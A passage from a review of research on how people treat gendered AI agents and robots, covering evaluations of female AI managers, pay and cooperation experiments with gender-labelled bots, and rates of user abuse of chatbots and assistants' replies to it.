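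This looks like a familiar double standard, in which people blame a woman for bad news that they would forgive from a man. The evidence is weaker than the sample of 556 suggests. There were six kinds of manager, two-thirds of participants lost, and the researchers analysed men and women separately, so each average for the losers comes from only about 30 people. The regression also compares people who lost under a female AI with people who won under a male human, so the reported penalty for the female AI includes the ordinary disappointment of losing.

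The penalty did not reappear in two larger, preregistered experiments by the same group, which used the same game (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*). In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of an AI manager. It called the manager "she", "he" or "the manager", and presented it as either a confident problem-solver or someone who gives in when challenged. The manager's gender had no significant effect on any of six ratings. The description of its ability did affect ratings, mostly among people who had lost.

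In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw a face instead of a description. To make the faces, the researchers showed other people pairs of blurred variants of one face and asked them to choose, for example, the one that looked more like a highly competent woman. Averaging many such choices produces a picture of what people imagine. This time gender had an effect, but it was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Participants rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and more trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, mainly when they had won.

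The advantage was small. The manager's perceived gender accounted for 0.9% of the variation in competence ratings, while winning or losing accounted for 5.9%. The face also may not have caused the advantage. People saw the faces so differently that the researchers grouped participants by the gender they perceived, not by the version they had been randomly assigned. The researchers asked about perceived gender at the end of the experiment, so people who already liked their manager may have remembered its face as softer and more feminine.

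Together, the three experiments give little evidence that people hold a female AI boss to a harsher standard. Only the smallest study suggests this, while one of the larger two found no difference and the other found a slight advantage for the female boss.

### Task, cue, user and culture

Some of the disagreement between studies is probably chance, but some comes from differences in what participants saw and did. The robot's task has the most consistent influence. In *People's Perceptions of Gendered Robots Performing Gender Stereotypical Tasks*, an online study with 89 people, Neuteboom and de Graaf found that robots seemed more competent when doing analytical work than social work. The robot's gender made no difference. People who know what a robot is doing may not need a stereotype to judge its competence.

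The task can also reverse the expected result. *Trusting Robocop* cites an experiment in which people rated a female robot as more competent than a male one at a stereotypically male task. One possible reason is that people sometimes give extra credit for doing well at something unexpected. Han and colleagues note that a feminine design can also have an advantage when the job calls for a stereotypically feminine quality, such as caution in a self-driving car. Service work seems to favour female machines more than most settings do. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* describes a 2022 experiment by Seo in which a female service robot produced more pleasure and satisfaction than a male one. This matters for service agents because their makers deploy them in the jobs where the stereotype helps.

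Many people also think of robots as male by default, which is one of the three main conclusions of *Gender and Robots* (2022), a review of studies up to 2018. This assumption may explain why participants in Grassini and Guidi's experiment rated robots in general as better suited to masculine tasks than to feminine ones. The researchers offer a second explanation. Their masculine tasks were mostly mechanical, while the feminine ones, such as giving therapy, depended on relationships. People may doubt that any robot can do tasks that depend on relationships, whatever it looks like.

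Stronger cues tend to have more effect, but only up to a point. Among the 35 papers on robots, body proportions and facial features most often changed people's judgements, while names and voices often changed nothing. Grassini and Guidi cite earlier work by their co-author Parlangeli in which a feminine robot seemed better suited to feminine tasks only if it looked very human. However, most of the significant effects came from showing people pictures, although two-thirds of the papers used a physical robot. Somebody looking at a picture can judge the robot by little except its appearance, whereas somebody who has played a game with it also knows whether it was slow or helpful.

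That is encouraging for companies whose products people use every day, but researchers have hardly tested whether it holds over time. In one study where people met a robot repeatedly, they formed their view of its warmth and competence within two minutes and did not revise it later. If that is typical, an early impression based on appearance could last.

The user's own gender matters in some studies, but with no clear pattern. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* found 16 outcomes for which the effect of the robot's gender depended on the participant's. People responded better to a robot of their own gender in eight of them and to one of the opposite gender in the other eight. Half of the own-gender results came from children, who smiled more at robots of their own gender and played with them more. In Grassini and Guidi's experiment, women rated the feminine robot as less intelligent than the masculine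 one (3.57 against 3.84 on a five-point scale), while men's ratings did not differ significantly.

Culture is the least studied of the four. Seaborn and colleagues give the example of the robot Pepper, which people may see as a boy in Japan and a woman in the West, partly because its maker marketed it differently. An experiment that treats Pepper as female would therefore test different things in Tokyo and London. Language alone seems to matter less. *(Hu)man-Like Robots* found no significant difference between German and English samples in how they gendered robots, even though German nouns, unlike English ones, have grammatical gender. The two cultures are similar in many other ways, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the world.

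### Attachment and stereotyping together

Giving a machine a gender can lead people to stereotype it, but companies still have a reason to do it. Martin and Mason (2022), in *Hey Siri, I Love You*, found that it also makes people fonder of the product. The largest of their five studies used 9,767 Amazon reviews of robot vacuum cleaners. Reviewers who called their vacuum "he" or "she" expressed more attachment to it. In the other studies, with 1,013 American participants, people described their feelings about their own vacuums, compared virtual assistants with and without a gender, or judged a new car. Staloch (2022), in *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology*, reports that the car was female for some participants, male for others and genderless for the rest.

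The reviews cannot show whether the gender or the attachment came first, since people may start to call a vacuum "she" because they have grown fond of it. The car experiment is better evidence, because nobody had owned the car. Giving the car a gender made it seem more human, which Martin and Mason regard as the source of the attachment. It also led people to stereotype the car. Martin told Reese (2023), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that people stereotype their gendered objects "in very traditional ways".

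A company that removes gender from its product to avoid encouraging the stereotype may therefore lose some of its customers' affection. Martin and Mason think companies get most of the benefits of gendered products, while the harm is spread across society. If so, a single firm that gives up gender would suffer a loss that its competitors avoid, which may help explain why voluntary change has been uneven. However, the studies did not measure sales, and price or brand loyalty may easily outweigh a little extra fondness.

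People grow more attached to a product that has a gender, whether male or female, so the finding gives Amazon no reason to prefer a woman's voice for Alexa. But it may give designers a reason to follow stereotypes once they have chosen a gender. In Grassini and Guidi's experiment, people did not find either the feminine or the masculine robot more humanlike overall, but they rated a robot as more humanlike when its personality matched its body. The gentle feminine robot averaged 2.48 and the decisive masculine one 2.41, while the mismatched pairs averaged 2.14 and 2.17. All four scores are low, and people saw only pictures of the robots. Still, because people grow attached to humanlike things, a company that wants its product to seem human would do slightly better with a gentle female assistant than with a decisive one.

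## Do people pay, trust and exploit male and female agents differently?

Two recent experiments had participants make choices with real money, rather than rate machines with nothing at stake. People paid a male-looking assistant more than a female-looking one, but they cooperated more with bots labelled female than with bots labelled male. These results can both be true because the cooperation mostly followed from what players expected their partners to do, while the payment did not depend on the assistant doing anything further.

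### Sharing money with Johan and Johanna

*There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes a University of Limerick study with 189 participants. The study compared three kinds of assistant in a virtual office: a traditional chatbot, a desktop robot with no face or movement, and a male or female avatar, Johan or Johanna, that sat next to the participant. When participants divided the money, Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan.

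*When AI Gets Personal*, an earlier interview study by Anand van Zelderen and three co-authors, used the same three kinds of agent and the same two names. White-collar workers in Switzerland wore headsets that showed them a virtual office, with a small window onto their real keyboard and mouse. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025) reports that they tended to turn towards Johan or Johanna when speaking, greet them with a hello or a wave, and say "please" and "thank you". With the desk robot, most stared at the screen and gave commands such as "explain". One woman said she felt Johanna was "in the same boat", working at a computer like her.

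The Limerick participants likewise trusted the humanlike assistants more than the chatbot and the robot, and gave them more money and more credit for the work. The assistants' appearance may not be the only reason. In the Swiss study, the chatbot answered only in text and in no more than 25 words. If the Limerick chatbot had the same limit, some participants may have paid it less because its answers contained less information. The comparison between Johan and Johanna avoids this problem because both had a human form and ran on the same technology.

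News reports disagree about what the 10.25% means. Landymore writes that Johanna got 10.25% less than Johan, which would mean Johan got 11.4% more than Johanna. Bhutia, in *AI Gender Bias*, writes that Johan got 10.25% more than Johanna, which would mean Johanna got 9.3% less than Johan.

That discrepancy matters less than how much the payments varied from person to person. Suppose that half the participants worked with each avatar and that the standard deviation of the payments was half the average payment. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 10% or more between two identical assistants about one time in six. If the payments varied half as much, a gap that large would appear about one time in 200. We therefore can't judge how secure the finding is from the percentage alone.

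### Why Johanna might have earned less

Participants also saw Johanna as less humanlike than Johan. They generally paid humanlike assistants more, so this could explain some of the gap. They may have paid Johanna less because she seemed less like a person, without thinking that a woman's work is worth less. But earlier research cited by Bazazi and colleagues found that people see female bots as more humanlike than male ones. Perhaps this Johanna had a stiffer face or a less natural voice than this Johan. An experiment with only one avatar of each gender cannot separate the effect of gender from the effects of other differences between the avatars.

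Participants offered no explanation that settles the matter. According to Bhutia, they said they didn't care about the assistant's gender and preferred AI that was clearly not human. Yet they paid the humanlike assistants more, which Landymore finds strange. The preference and the payments are compatible, because someone may prefer to work with a plain tool and still feel mean about underpaying a humanlike figure in the next chair. A participant who had met only Johanna had no Johan to compare her with, and could sincerely deny a gender bias that appears only in the averages.

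Mary Hausfeld, a co-author of the study, thinks the design of AI systems can "activate those same assumptions and biases" that people have about each other. That is a plausible explanation for the gap, but we can't tell from the payments which assumption participants made. They might have thought that Johanna contributed less, would mind less, or was less of a colleague.

### A game that separates distrust from exploitation

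Bazazi and colleagues ran a cooperation game that shows motives more clearly. Players chose between "go team" (cooperate) and "go solo" (defect). Each player scored 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 100 and the cooperator got the lowest possible score. Players' points earned them a bonus that averaged £3.91.

Bazazi and colleagues recruited 223 women and 179 men in the United Kingdom in July 2023 and registered the design in advance. Each participant played ten rounds, each with a new partner. The first two partners were described only as a human and a bot. The other eight were a human and a bot with each of four labels: female, male, non-binary, and "does not identify with a gender". No partner was real. Software picked their moves at random, so any difference in how participants treated the labels came from the participants.

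Participants also predicted each partner's move, which distinguishes distrust (defecting against an expected defector) from exploitation (defecting against an expected cooperator). A player who exploits a partner expects that cooperating would give them both 70 points, but defects to get 100.

Bazazi and colleagues report how often players defected and what share of those defections were exploitative. Multiplying the two gives exploitation as a share of all plays. For example, players defected against female-labelled partners 41.4% of the time, and 48.6% of those defections were exploitative, so they exploited the partner in 20.1% of plays. The table shows this share for all four labels, with human and AI partners pooled. The last column counts only the plays in which the player expected the partner to cooperate.

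| Partner's label | Cooperated | Defected from distrust | Exploited | Exploited when expecting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 58.6% | 21.3% | 20.1% | 28% |
| Male | 39.7% | 49.2% | 11.1% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 50.0% | 27.6% | 22.4% | 34% |
| No gender | 48.6% | 32.5% | 18.9% | 31% |

Players cooperated more with female-labelled partners than with male-labelled ones, but also exploited them more. Players distrusted male-labelled partners in about half of all plays, far more often than any others. Bazazi and colleagues found that the male label differed significantly from the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. They describe the motive to exploit as most prevalent against female partners, which is true as a share of defections. As a share of all plays, exploitation was slightly more common against non-binary partners, though that small difference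 could be due to chance.

### What players expected

The last column changes how to interpret the exploitation. Participants expected a female-labelled partner to cooperate in 73% of plays and a male-labelled one in only 40%. When they did expect cooperation, they took advantage of it 28% of the time for both labels. They therefore saw more opportunities to exploit female-labelled partners but were no more likely to take them.

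Expectations also explain most of the difference in cooperation. If participants had been as pessimistic about female-labelled partners as about male-labelled ones, and had otherwise played the same way, their cooperation with female-labelled partners would have fallen from 58.6% to about 42%, close to the 39.7% with male-labelled partners.

This would be little comfort to a real woman in the game, who would still face exploitation nearly twice as often as a man. But it matters for identifying the kind of stereotype involved, because the harm here comes from the flattering belief that women are cooperative.

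At best, these expectations greatly exaggerated a small difference between women and men. Participants' expectations of female and male partners differed by 33 percentage points, but women in the sample cooperated only 7 points more often than men, in about 52% of plays against 45%. Bazazi and colleagues call the expectations justified on the grounds that women tend to cooperate more, but a meta-analysis of 272 studies that their paper cites found no significant overall difference between women and men.

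Participants entered their choice and their prediction on the same screen, so the predictions may not explain the choices. Someone who wanted the 100 points may have predicted defection to feel better about defecting, and the method would count that as distrust. To check the link between predictions and choices, the researchers shuffled both at random and compared the results with the real data. The two went together more than chance would produce, but this test can't show that the prediction came first.

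### Do bots get the same treatment as people?

The figures in the table combine human and bot partners. For bots alone, cooperation was 14.7 percentage points higher when the bot was labelled female than when it was labelled male, in both the preprint and the published article. That gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The gap for human partners was larger, at 23.1 points (62.2% against 39.1%). The label may matter less for bots, but the difference between the two gaps is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance.

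The published article also compares human and AI partners with the same label. Participants cooperated significantly less with female AI than with female humans (p = 0.038), but the other three labels showed no significant difference. This is weak evidence of a special penalty for female AI. With four tests, the chance that at least one falls below the usual 5% threshold is nearly one in five even if no real differences exist, and a test of all the labels together found no significant difference (p = 0.49).

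The evidence that people exploit bots more than humans is much stronger. In the published version, exploitation accounts for 41.1% of defections against AI and 29.9% of those against humans, or about 21% and 15% of all plays. These shares of defections are slightly higher than in the preprint, while overall cooperation rates are slightly lower, at 47.8% with AI and 50.7% with humans. The new cooperation rates equal the averages of the eight rounds with gender labels, so the preprint probably also included the two opening rounds.

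According to the article's abstract, participants distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans, but in the results, defection from distrust was most frequent against male humans. Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* summarises the findings more accurately, saying that exploitation and distrust towards AI "mirrored" the patterns seen with human partners.

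Both men and women cooperated more with AI labelled female than with AI labelled male, so it would be wrong to say that men take advantage of female bots while women cooperate with them. Women cooperated with female AI 61% of the time and with male AI 44%, while men did so 48% and 36% of the time. Men cooperated less with bots in general (42.7%) than with humans (47.9%), whereas women hardly distinguished between them. The preprint also reported that women were especially cooperative with female AI. The published version uses a different statistical test and no longer reports a significant effect of that kind, though its discussion section still mentions one.

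### How far the game resembles ordinary use

Bazazi and colleagues told participants that the bots had learned the game by watching humans and playing each other, and then had to identify with a gender "based on their experience with the game". A player could reasonably take this to mean that a female bot had learned to play as women do. Amazon chose Alexa's voice, so users have no similar reason to think that Alexa learned to behave as women do. The game may therefore overstate how much a voice or a name would affect people's expectations of a service agent.

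Each participant also met partners with all four labels within a few minutes, and little else changed between partners. This made gender hard to ignore, and some participants may have felt they were supposed to respond to it. Han and colleagues found no effect of calling an AI manager "she" or "he" in a written description, even though they asked participants to report the manager's gender as an attention check. Each of their participants dealt with only one manager and read a description of its ability. People may rely on gender mainly when they have no other information.

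People cooperated with bots that did not identify with a gender 48.5% of the time, clearly more than with male bots. This is a little puzzling if people think of machines as male by default, because they should then have treated both kinds of bot the same way. Perhaps a bot that declares it has no gender makes a different impression from one whose gender never comes up.

### Being nice and being paid

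People could think female bots are nicer and still not pay Johanna more. Cooperating in the game earns a player more only if the partner cooperates too, so it isn't generosity, and a selfish player has no reason to care about a partner's niceness except as a chance to exploit it. A participant dividing money after the work is done has nothing left to gain from the assistant's goodwill. Someone could even pay Johanna less *because* she seems nice, assuming she won't mind. Neither study tested this, but if it is true, both results fit a pattern in which people expect more from a female agent and give it less.

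The two studies also seem to disagree about trust. People in the Limerick study tended to trust the male-presenting agents more, according to Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026), while players in the game trusted the female-labelled ones more. This may be because trusting an assistant to get a task right is about competence, while trusting a partner not to cheat is closer to warmth. But most experiments find no effect of a robot's gender on how competent people think it is, so if Johanna lost money because she seemed less able, the Limerick result is an exception.

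*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports a third experiment, in which three players negotiated over a deal. In mixed groups, players presented as AI earned about 18% less than those presented as human. Participants offered AI opponents less from their first proposal of a round. They may have thought that an AI would settle for less or that it deserved less, but the experiment doesn't show which. The tasks in these experiments are too different for a close comparison, but the cost of being seen as an AI looks at least as large as the cost of being seen as a female one.

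### What a replication would need

A second Limerick study should use more avatars, perhaps ten male and ten female, each with its own voice. Separate judges should match them beforehand for how natural and humanlike they seem. If the female avatars were still at a disadvantage, Johanna's gender would be a much better explanation for her disadvantage than her animation.

It would also need more people. If the true gap is 0.2 standard deviations, as in the example above, researchers need about 390 participants for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or roughly 780 in total. That is four times the original sample. Headsets for everyone would be expensive, but a first attempt could use ordinary screens, since the question about gender does not depend on virtual reality.

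Before dividing the money, participants could estimate how much of the work the assistant did, which would help separate credit for the work from generosity. They should also know where the assistant's share goes, because an AI can't spend it and a participant who assumes it returns to the university has a good reason to keep it. Comparing the assistants with human colleagues who do the same work under the same names would show whether Johanna's disadvantage is larger or smaller than a woman's.

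A new version of the cooperation game should pair each participant with partners of one gender only, and should not explain how the bots came to identify with it. Players should predict their partner's choice before making their own and earn money for correct predictions, so that making up a prediction to excuse their own choice would cost them money. Bazazi and colleagues used single rounds and British participants, and they recommend testing repeated play and other countries. Repeated play is especially relevant to service agents because people use the same assistant every day. If a player has seen a male-labelled bot cooperate five times in a row, that record is much better evidence of what the bot will do next than its label is.

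The most useful experiment would have the same people do both tasks with the same agents. If the people who most expect a female agent to cooperate also pay it least, believing that it is nice would be a likely cause of both. If the two are unrelated, the pay gap needs another explanation.

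## Do people order about and abuse agents cast as subordinates?

Some users insult conversational agents, ask them for sex or threaten them. Published rates range from about 4% to 30%, depending on the agent and how the abuse was counted, and the often-repeated figure of 50% has much weaker support. Female personas seem to attract more sexual remarks than male ones, although hardly any of the evidence comes from experiments that randomly assigned users to agents.

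### Where the figure of 50% comes from

In the January 2026 article on the UTS website, Vijeyarasa wrote that a 2025 study found that up to 50% of human-machine exchanges were verbally abusive. Carroll, in *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?*, repeated the figure and named the study's journal and month of publication. The paper that matches those details is Gupta and Chhabria (2026), *Allusions of Dystopian Technocultures*. Its abstract describes an analysis of how AI in sex work and care work affects women and mentions no count of conversations, so the figure probably came from another source.

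The claim that up to 50% of interactions with conversational agents are verbally abusive probably originated with Sheryl Brahnam, a computer scientist at Missouri State University who has studied the abuse of these agents for two decades. In an interview with Faggella in *Calling Siri Names?*, Brahnam estimated that about 10% to 50% of interactions are abusive. Siegel repeated the range in *The Ethical Implications of the Chatbot User Experience* without Brahnam's broad definition of abuse. It covered language that nobody would accept between people, but also any use of an agent for something other than its purpose, such as a student politely chatting with a teaching agent about drugs. The claim therefore takes the top of Brahnam's range and applies it to verbal abuse alone, which is only part of what Brahnam counted.

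Two other figures in Vijeyarasa's article need similar care. Vijeyarasa writes that 18% of interactions with a female agent focused on sex, compared with 10% with a male agent and 2% with a robot of no gender. She attributes this to a 2023 experiment, but the three categories match those in a study of chat logs that Brahnam co-wrote in 2012, so the figures may be much older and may not come from an experiment. She also reports that the Brazilian bank Bradesco counted 95,000 sexually harassing messages to its female chatbot in one year, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many messages the chatbot received in total.

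### Counting abuse in real conversations

The rate of abuse depends heavily on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If 1% of messages are abusive and each conversation has 20 messages, about 18% of conversations will contain at least one abusive message, assuming the abuse is spread at random. Abuse probably clusters in fewer conversations than that, but the per-conversation rate can still be several times the per-message rate.

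The early figures come from Jabberwacky, an online chatbot that anyone could talk to about anything. Antonella De Angeli, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and a colleague found that 11% of its conversations were about "hard-core sex". Times Higher Education also reported that 10% of the words people used were offensive. That would put a swear word or an insult in almost every sentence of ordinary length, so the 10% may refer to something other than words.

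Much larger samples came from a competition in which Amazon let university teams test their chatbots on its American customers. In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser estimated that 4% of 360,000 such conversations included sexually explicit remarks. They searched for keywords and then separated sexual harassment from general offence by hand. In a check on 1,000 conversations, 88% of what the keyword filter flagged was offensive, and the filter caught 78% of the offensive content. Correcting for both errors would raise the estimate only to about 4.5%. A later study of 600,000 conversations, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019), found abuse in about 5%, most of it sexual.

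While checking the transcripts for bugs and missing functions, Cercas Curry found users threatening to rape the chatbot (New Statesman, 2021). The 5% figure comes from customers who were chatting with a university's experimental bot and knew about the competition, although the magazine gives it as a figure for "interactions with Alexa". Someone who asks Alexa for a ten-minute timer has less occasion to be abusive and less reason to test how the machine will react.

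| Agent | Purpose | Unit and type of abuse | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabberwacky | Open conversation | Conversations about "hard-core sex" | 11% |
| Kuki (formerly Mitsuku) | Open conversation | Conversations, abusive or sexual | Up to 30% |
| Competition chatbot, first count | Open conversation | Conversations, sexually explicit | About 4% |
| Competition chatbot, second count | Open conversation | Conversations, mostly sexual abuse | About 5% |
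| Robin Labs assistant | Help for drivers | Interactions, sexually explicit | At least 5% |
| CarbonBot | Selling carbon offsets | Labels on single messages, any abuse | 6.7% |

The rate for Kuki, whose persona is an anime-style young woman, comes from its developer, Steve Worswick, cited in techUK's *Inclusive Conversational AI*. Robin Labs also reported on its own product, according to a passage from UNESCO's 2019 report quoted in The Hustle. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was calculated.

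Kuki and Jabberwacky fit the expectation that chatbots made only for conversation attract more abuse, since their users have time to spare and often want to test them. CarbonBot is an exception, because its rate of 6.7% is higher than the competition chatbot's, even though a rate for messages would normally be lower than a rate for conversations. CarbonBot tried to persuade people to pay for the carbon emissions of their flights, and some may have disliked the sales pitch. The count also included much milder language.

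### Who decides what is abusive

The CarbonBot figure comes from *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), the most careful attempt to label this kind of abuse. Its eight raters were gender studies students in their early twenties, six of them women and two non-binary. They read 6,837 user messages in context, and at least three of them rated each message on a scale from friendly to strongly abusive. The mildest grade of abuse was "impolite, mildly offensive but still conversational".

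At least one student found abuse in 27% of the messages, but only 20% of individual ratings were in the abusive range. The first figure is higher because it counts a message as abusive even if only one student rated it that way. The students agreed well on sexual harassment (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less well on sexism (0.63), partly because some regarded all sexual harassment as sexist.

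Neither the 27% nor the 20% figure measures how common abuse is. The messages came from CarbonBot, the competition chatbot Alana and a version of ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. For Alana and ELIZA, the researchers used long lists of profanities and hate terms to help pick conversations, so that the students would have enough abuse to label. The students received the full set of messages only for CarbonBot.

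The collection is better evidence of what the abuse is like. The abuse targeted the agent in 92% of cases, whereas only 47% of the abuse in a comparable set of tweets targeted the person the writer was talking to. About 40% of the abuse was sexual harassment, 19% was sexist and 12% attacked the agent's intelligence. Racist abuse was rare and was mostly about someone other than the agent.

Some of this abuse may not be hostile. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, argue that some insults are play or a way of letting off steam, and note that amateur developers have published Alexa add-ons that exist only to insult the user. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, found that users were partly curious about what the chatbot could understand. They concluded that people treat a talking computer as "something not quite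 an object yet not quite human". This qualifies the CASA theory, under which people should insult a chatbot about as often as they insult each other. According to Lima and Morisseau's account of the same study, users insulted the chatbot far more often and more aggressively than that, knowing that their words could do no harm.

### What is known about newer chatbots

Lima and Morisseau point out that Apple, Amazon and Google do not release their customers' conversations with assistants, so nobody outside these companies can say how common abuse of the assistants is. They overstate slightly when they write that the published studies used interactions designed for research, because Cercas Curry and Rieser studied conversations with real customers through the competition. But those conversations were with chatbots from 2017 and 2018, which often misunderstood what people said.

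Recent studies of agents that run on large language models have looked more at the harm agents do to users. Zhang (2024) analysed 35,390 excerpts from conversations with the companion app Replika and sorted the chatbot's harmful behaviour into six categories, including verbal abuse and harassment. Users had chosen to share these excerpts on a forum, so counting the users' insults in them would not show how often Replika users in general insult the chatbot.

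Companion apps also make abuse harder to define. *He, her, they robot* (Hook and Sassine, 2026) describes Ani, an animated character added to the chatbot Grok in 2025, whose design encourages users to build up affection to unlock a sexual mode. Most definitions would class a sexual message to a bank's chatbot as harassment, but Ani is designed to invite such messages. The article also describes the AI clone that the influencer Caryn Marjorie launched in 2023 and soon turned against, after sexually explicit and threatening chats became the norm. The article is a legal argument and gives no rate of abuse for either product.

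It is hard to tell whether the older rates still apply. Language models misunderstand people less often, which reduces one cause of swearing, but they also seem more human, which may provoke abuse. Keijsers, Eyssel and Bartneck (2021) analysed 283 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and found more verbal aggression and more sexual comments when it appeared more humanlike. In some of these conversations, the abuse may have made Cleverbot seem more humanlike, since it learned from its users and an insult can draw a lively answer.

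### Does a female persona attract more abuse?

Brahnam and De Angeli's *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents* (2012) is the main comparison of female and male personas. They compiled a dictionary of sexual slang and derogatory terms and searched for them in the logs of nine chatbots. Six of the chatbots had a visible human form (three male, three female), two had a gender but no visible human form, and one looked like a robot. Users directed more sexual talk and more swearing at the female chatbots.

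The ConvAbuse collection shows a similar pattern for sexual abuse but not for abuse in general. Alana, which had a woman's name and voice, received more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than ELIZA, which had a woman's name but no voice, or CarbonBot, which had no gender. ELIZA and CarbonBot received more insults to their intelligence and more general abuse. Cercas Curry and colleagues infer that a female name alone may not be enough to bring out strong stereotypes.

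Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of gender, because the three agents differed in almost everything else. Americans spoke to Alana at home in 2017 and 2018, while ELIZA's users typed to it on a Slovenian research institute's website between 2002 and 2007. The nine chatbots of 2012 are easier to compare, but the female ones may have attracted more users looking for sexual conversation.

Comparing agents that do the same job avoids some of these problems. *How should Conversational Agent systems respond to sexual harassment?* (De Grazia, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 study by Silvervarg and others of characters in a mathematics game for schoolchildren. The children abused the androgynous-looking character less than the female one, and the male character least of all. This supports an effect of gender, though adults alone with a phone may behave very differently from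 children in a classroom.

Google could run a much better test with data from the countries where it randomly assigned users Assistant's red or orange voice. If users who started with the female-sounding red voice insulted or propositioned Assistant more often, the voice would be the only plausible cause. Google has not published such a comparison.

These studies vary an agent's gender but not its rank. They do not compare a maid with a female tax adviser, so they cannot show whether people abuse an agent *because* it is a subordinate. De Angeli's and Brahnam's impressions suggest that users may instead be defending their own rank. De Angeli told Times Higher Education that some users seemed to feel machines were a threat that needed "to be put in their place", and Brahnam told Faggella that people get upset when agents act too human. If so, an obedient agent could attract less abuse than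 one that oversteps its role, such as Jabberwock, a chatbot that learned from its users and might announce that it was God.

### Orders, interruptions and apologies

Most people who use an assistant never threaten it, but a hierarchy can also show in milder conduct. Giving orders is poor evidence by itself, because short commands are how these products work. How people phrase their requests is more informative. The Swiss office workers were politer to Johan and Johanna than to the desk robot, so people seem to be more courteous to an agent with a human form, at least at first.

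In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Amama Mahmood and Chien-Ming Huang (2024) had 40 people use an assistant that made mistakes. The assistant had a feminine, masculine or ambiguous voice, and after a mistake it either apologised or offered compensation. Men interrupted it more often than women did when it made mistakes, whichever voice it had. But men preferred an apologetic feminine assistant to an apologetic masculine one.

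An apology slightly lowers the speaker's standing relative to the listener, so we would expect this preference if men are more comfortable with deference from a woman. Another possible explanation is that apologies made the feminine assistant seem warm, as people expect women to be, and that rank played no part. A sample of 40 is too small to show which explanation is right. The interruption results do count against the idea that female voices invite rudeness, because men were equally ready to talk over a masculine assistant.

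### How assistants answered in 2017, and what changed

In 2017 Leah Fessler, a journalist at Quartz, insulted and propositioned Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home and recorded their answers. According to *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025), the assistants tended to thank the user, evade the remark, flirt or joke. Siri answered one sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could", later the title of a UNESCO report. Google Home often said only that it did not understand. Fessler wanted assistants to say that sexual harassment was unacceptable and to offer a link to information about it. Siegel was less critical of Google's answer, since people who face harassment may also choose not to engage.

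More than 150,000 people signed a petition asking Apple and Amazon to make their assistants push back against abuse. Lima and Morisseau report that companies responded by making the answers more assertive and sometimes having the assistants scold the user. The changes were uneven, and by 2019 Siri answered the same insult with "I don't know how to respond to that", which is no longer flirtatious but still isn't an objection.

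Cercas Curry and Rieser repeated Fessler's test more systematically in 2018, with 35 prompts based on what real customers had said. By then, Siri mostly told users off for sexualised insults, while the other commercial assistants tended to give no answer or say they did not understand. The assistants often responded to sexual demands with search results. In their 2019 study, which used 109 prompts, Cortana politely refused 17% of the time and Alexa 2%.

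They also tested whether flirtatious answers come from bad training data. They trained a chatbot on 20,000 Reddit exchanges after filtering out profanity, but 44% of its answers could still pass for flirting. A chatbot trained without insults does not learn to recognise them. Bland replies can also sound like encouragement, such as asking to hear more when a user mentions enjoying pornography.

### Which answers work

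Cercas Curry and Rieser then asked 472 online raters how acceptable the assistants' answers would be in a workplace, on a scale from 0 to 1. Polite refusal scored highest (0.48), followed by silence (0.45) and telling the user off (0.42). Flirting and insulting the user back came last, at 0.34 each. Telling the user off did relatively well after an insult, but after a sexual demand raters preferred an answer that avoided the subject. Raters aged 45 and over particularly disliked jokes.

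Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly in that study, but they diverged in a small study of 11 women and 11 men by De Grazia and colleagues. In response to a request to undress, the women favoured an answer that called the request sexual harassment, while the men favoured "I'm digital". Participants also heard answers in a synthetic voice. For each question, at least eight women and at least eight men preferred an assertive tone to a neutral or angry one.

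Onlookers' ratings show which responses they approve of, but those may not be the responses that stop an abuser. *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020), by Hyojin Chin, Lebogang Molefi and Mun Yong Yi, came closer to testing what does. The researchers had 98 people verbally abuse three voice agents, one of which avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. People felt less angry and more guilty after abusing the empathetic agent. The researchers chose these emotions because earlier work had linked less anger and more guilt to less aggression, but they did not measure whether anyone became less abusive.

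The participants also insulted the agent because they were instructed to. Cercas Curry and Rieser had raised this objection to an earlier study by Chin and Yi, which used the same three styles of answer, and noted that another team had dropped a similar design after a pilot produced unnatural conversations. A person who insults a machine at a researcher's request has little to feel guilty about and may mainly feel embarrassed. Someone who does it for fun at home might find a hurt-sounding reply amusing and carry on.

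A reply to abuse can also affect people who overhear it. In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (2021), Katie Winkle and co-authors showed school pupils a female robot responding to sexist abuse. Girls found the robot more credible when it argued back, and gender bias fell among boys. The pupils had not abused the robot themselves, so these results concern bystanders. They are still relevant to a smart speaker in a family kitchen, where children may hear both the insult and the reply.

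Evidence on actual behaviour is scarce and comes from other settings. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite one study in which reprimands failed to reduce abuse of teaching agents and another in which they reduced hate speech on Twitter. Robots had some success by disengaging from the abuser or by moving closer to an authority figure. A company could learn more by randomly varying its replies to abusive users and recording what they say next, which would measure the abuse itself without requiring anyone to pretend.

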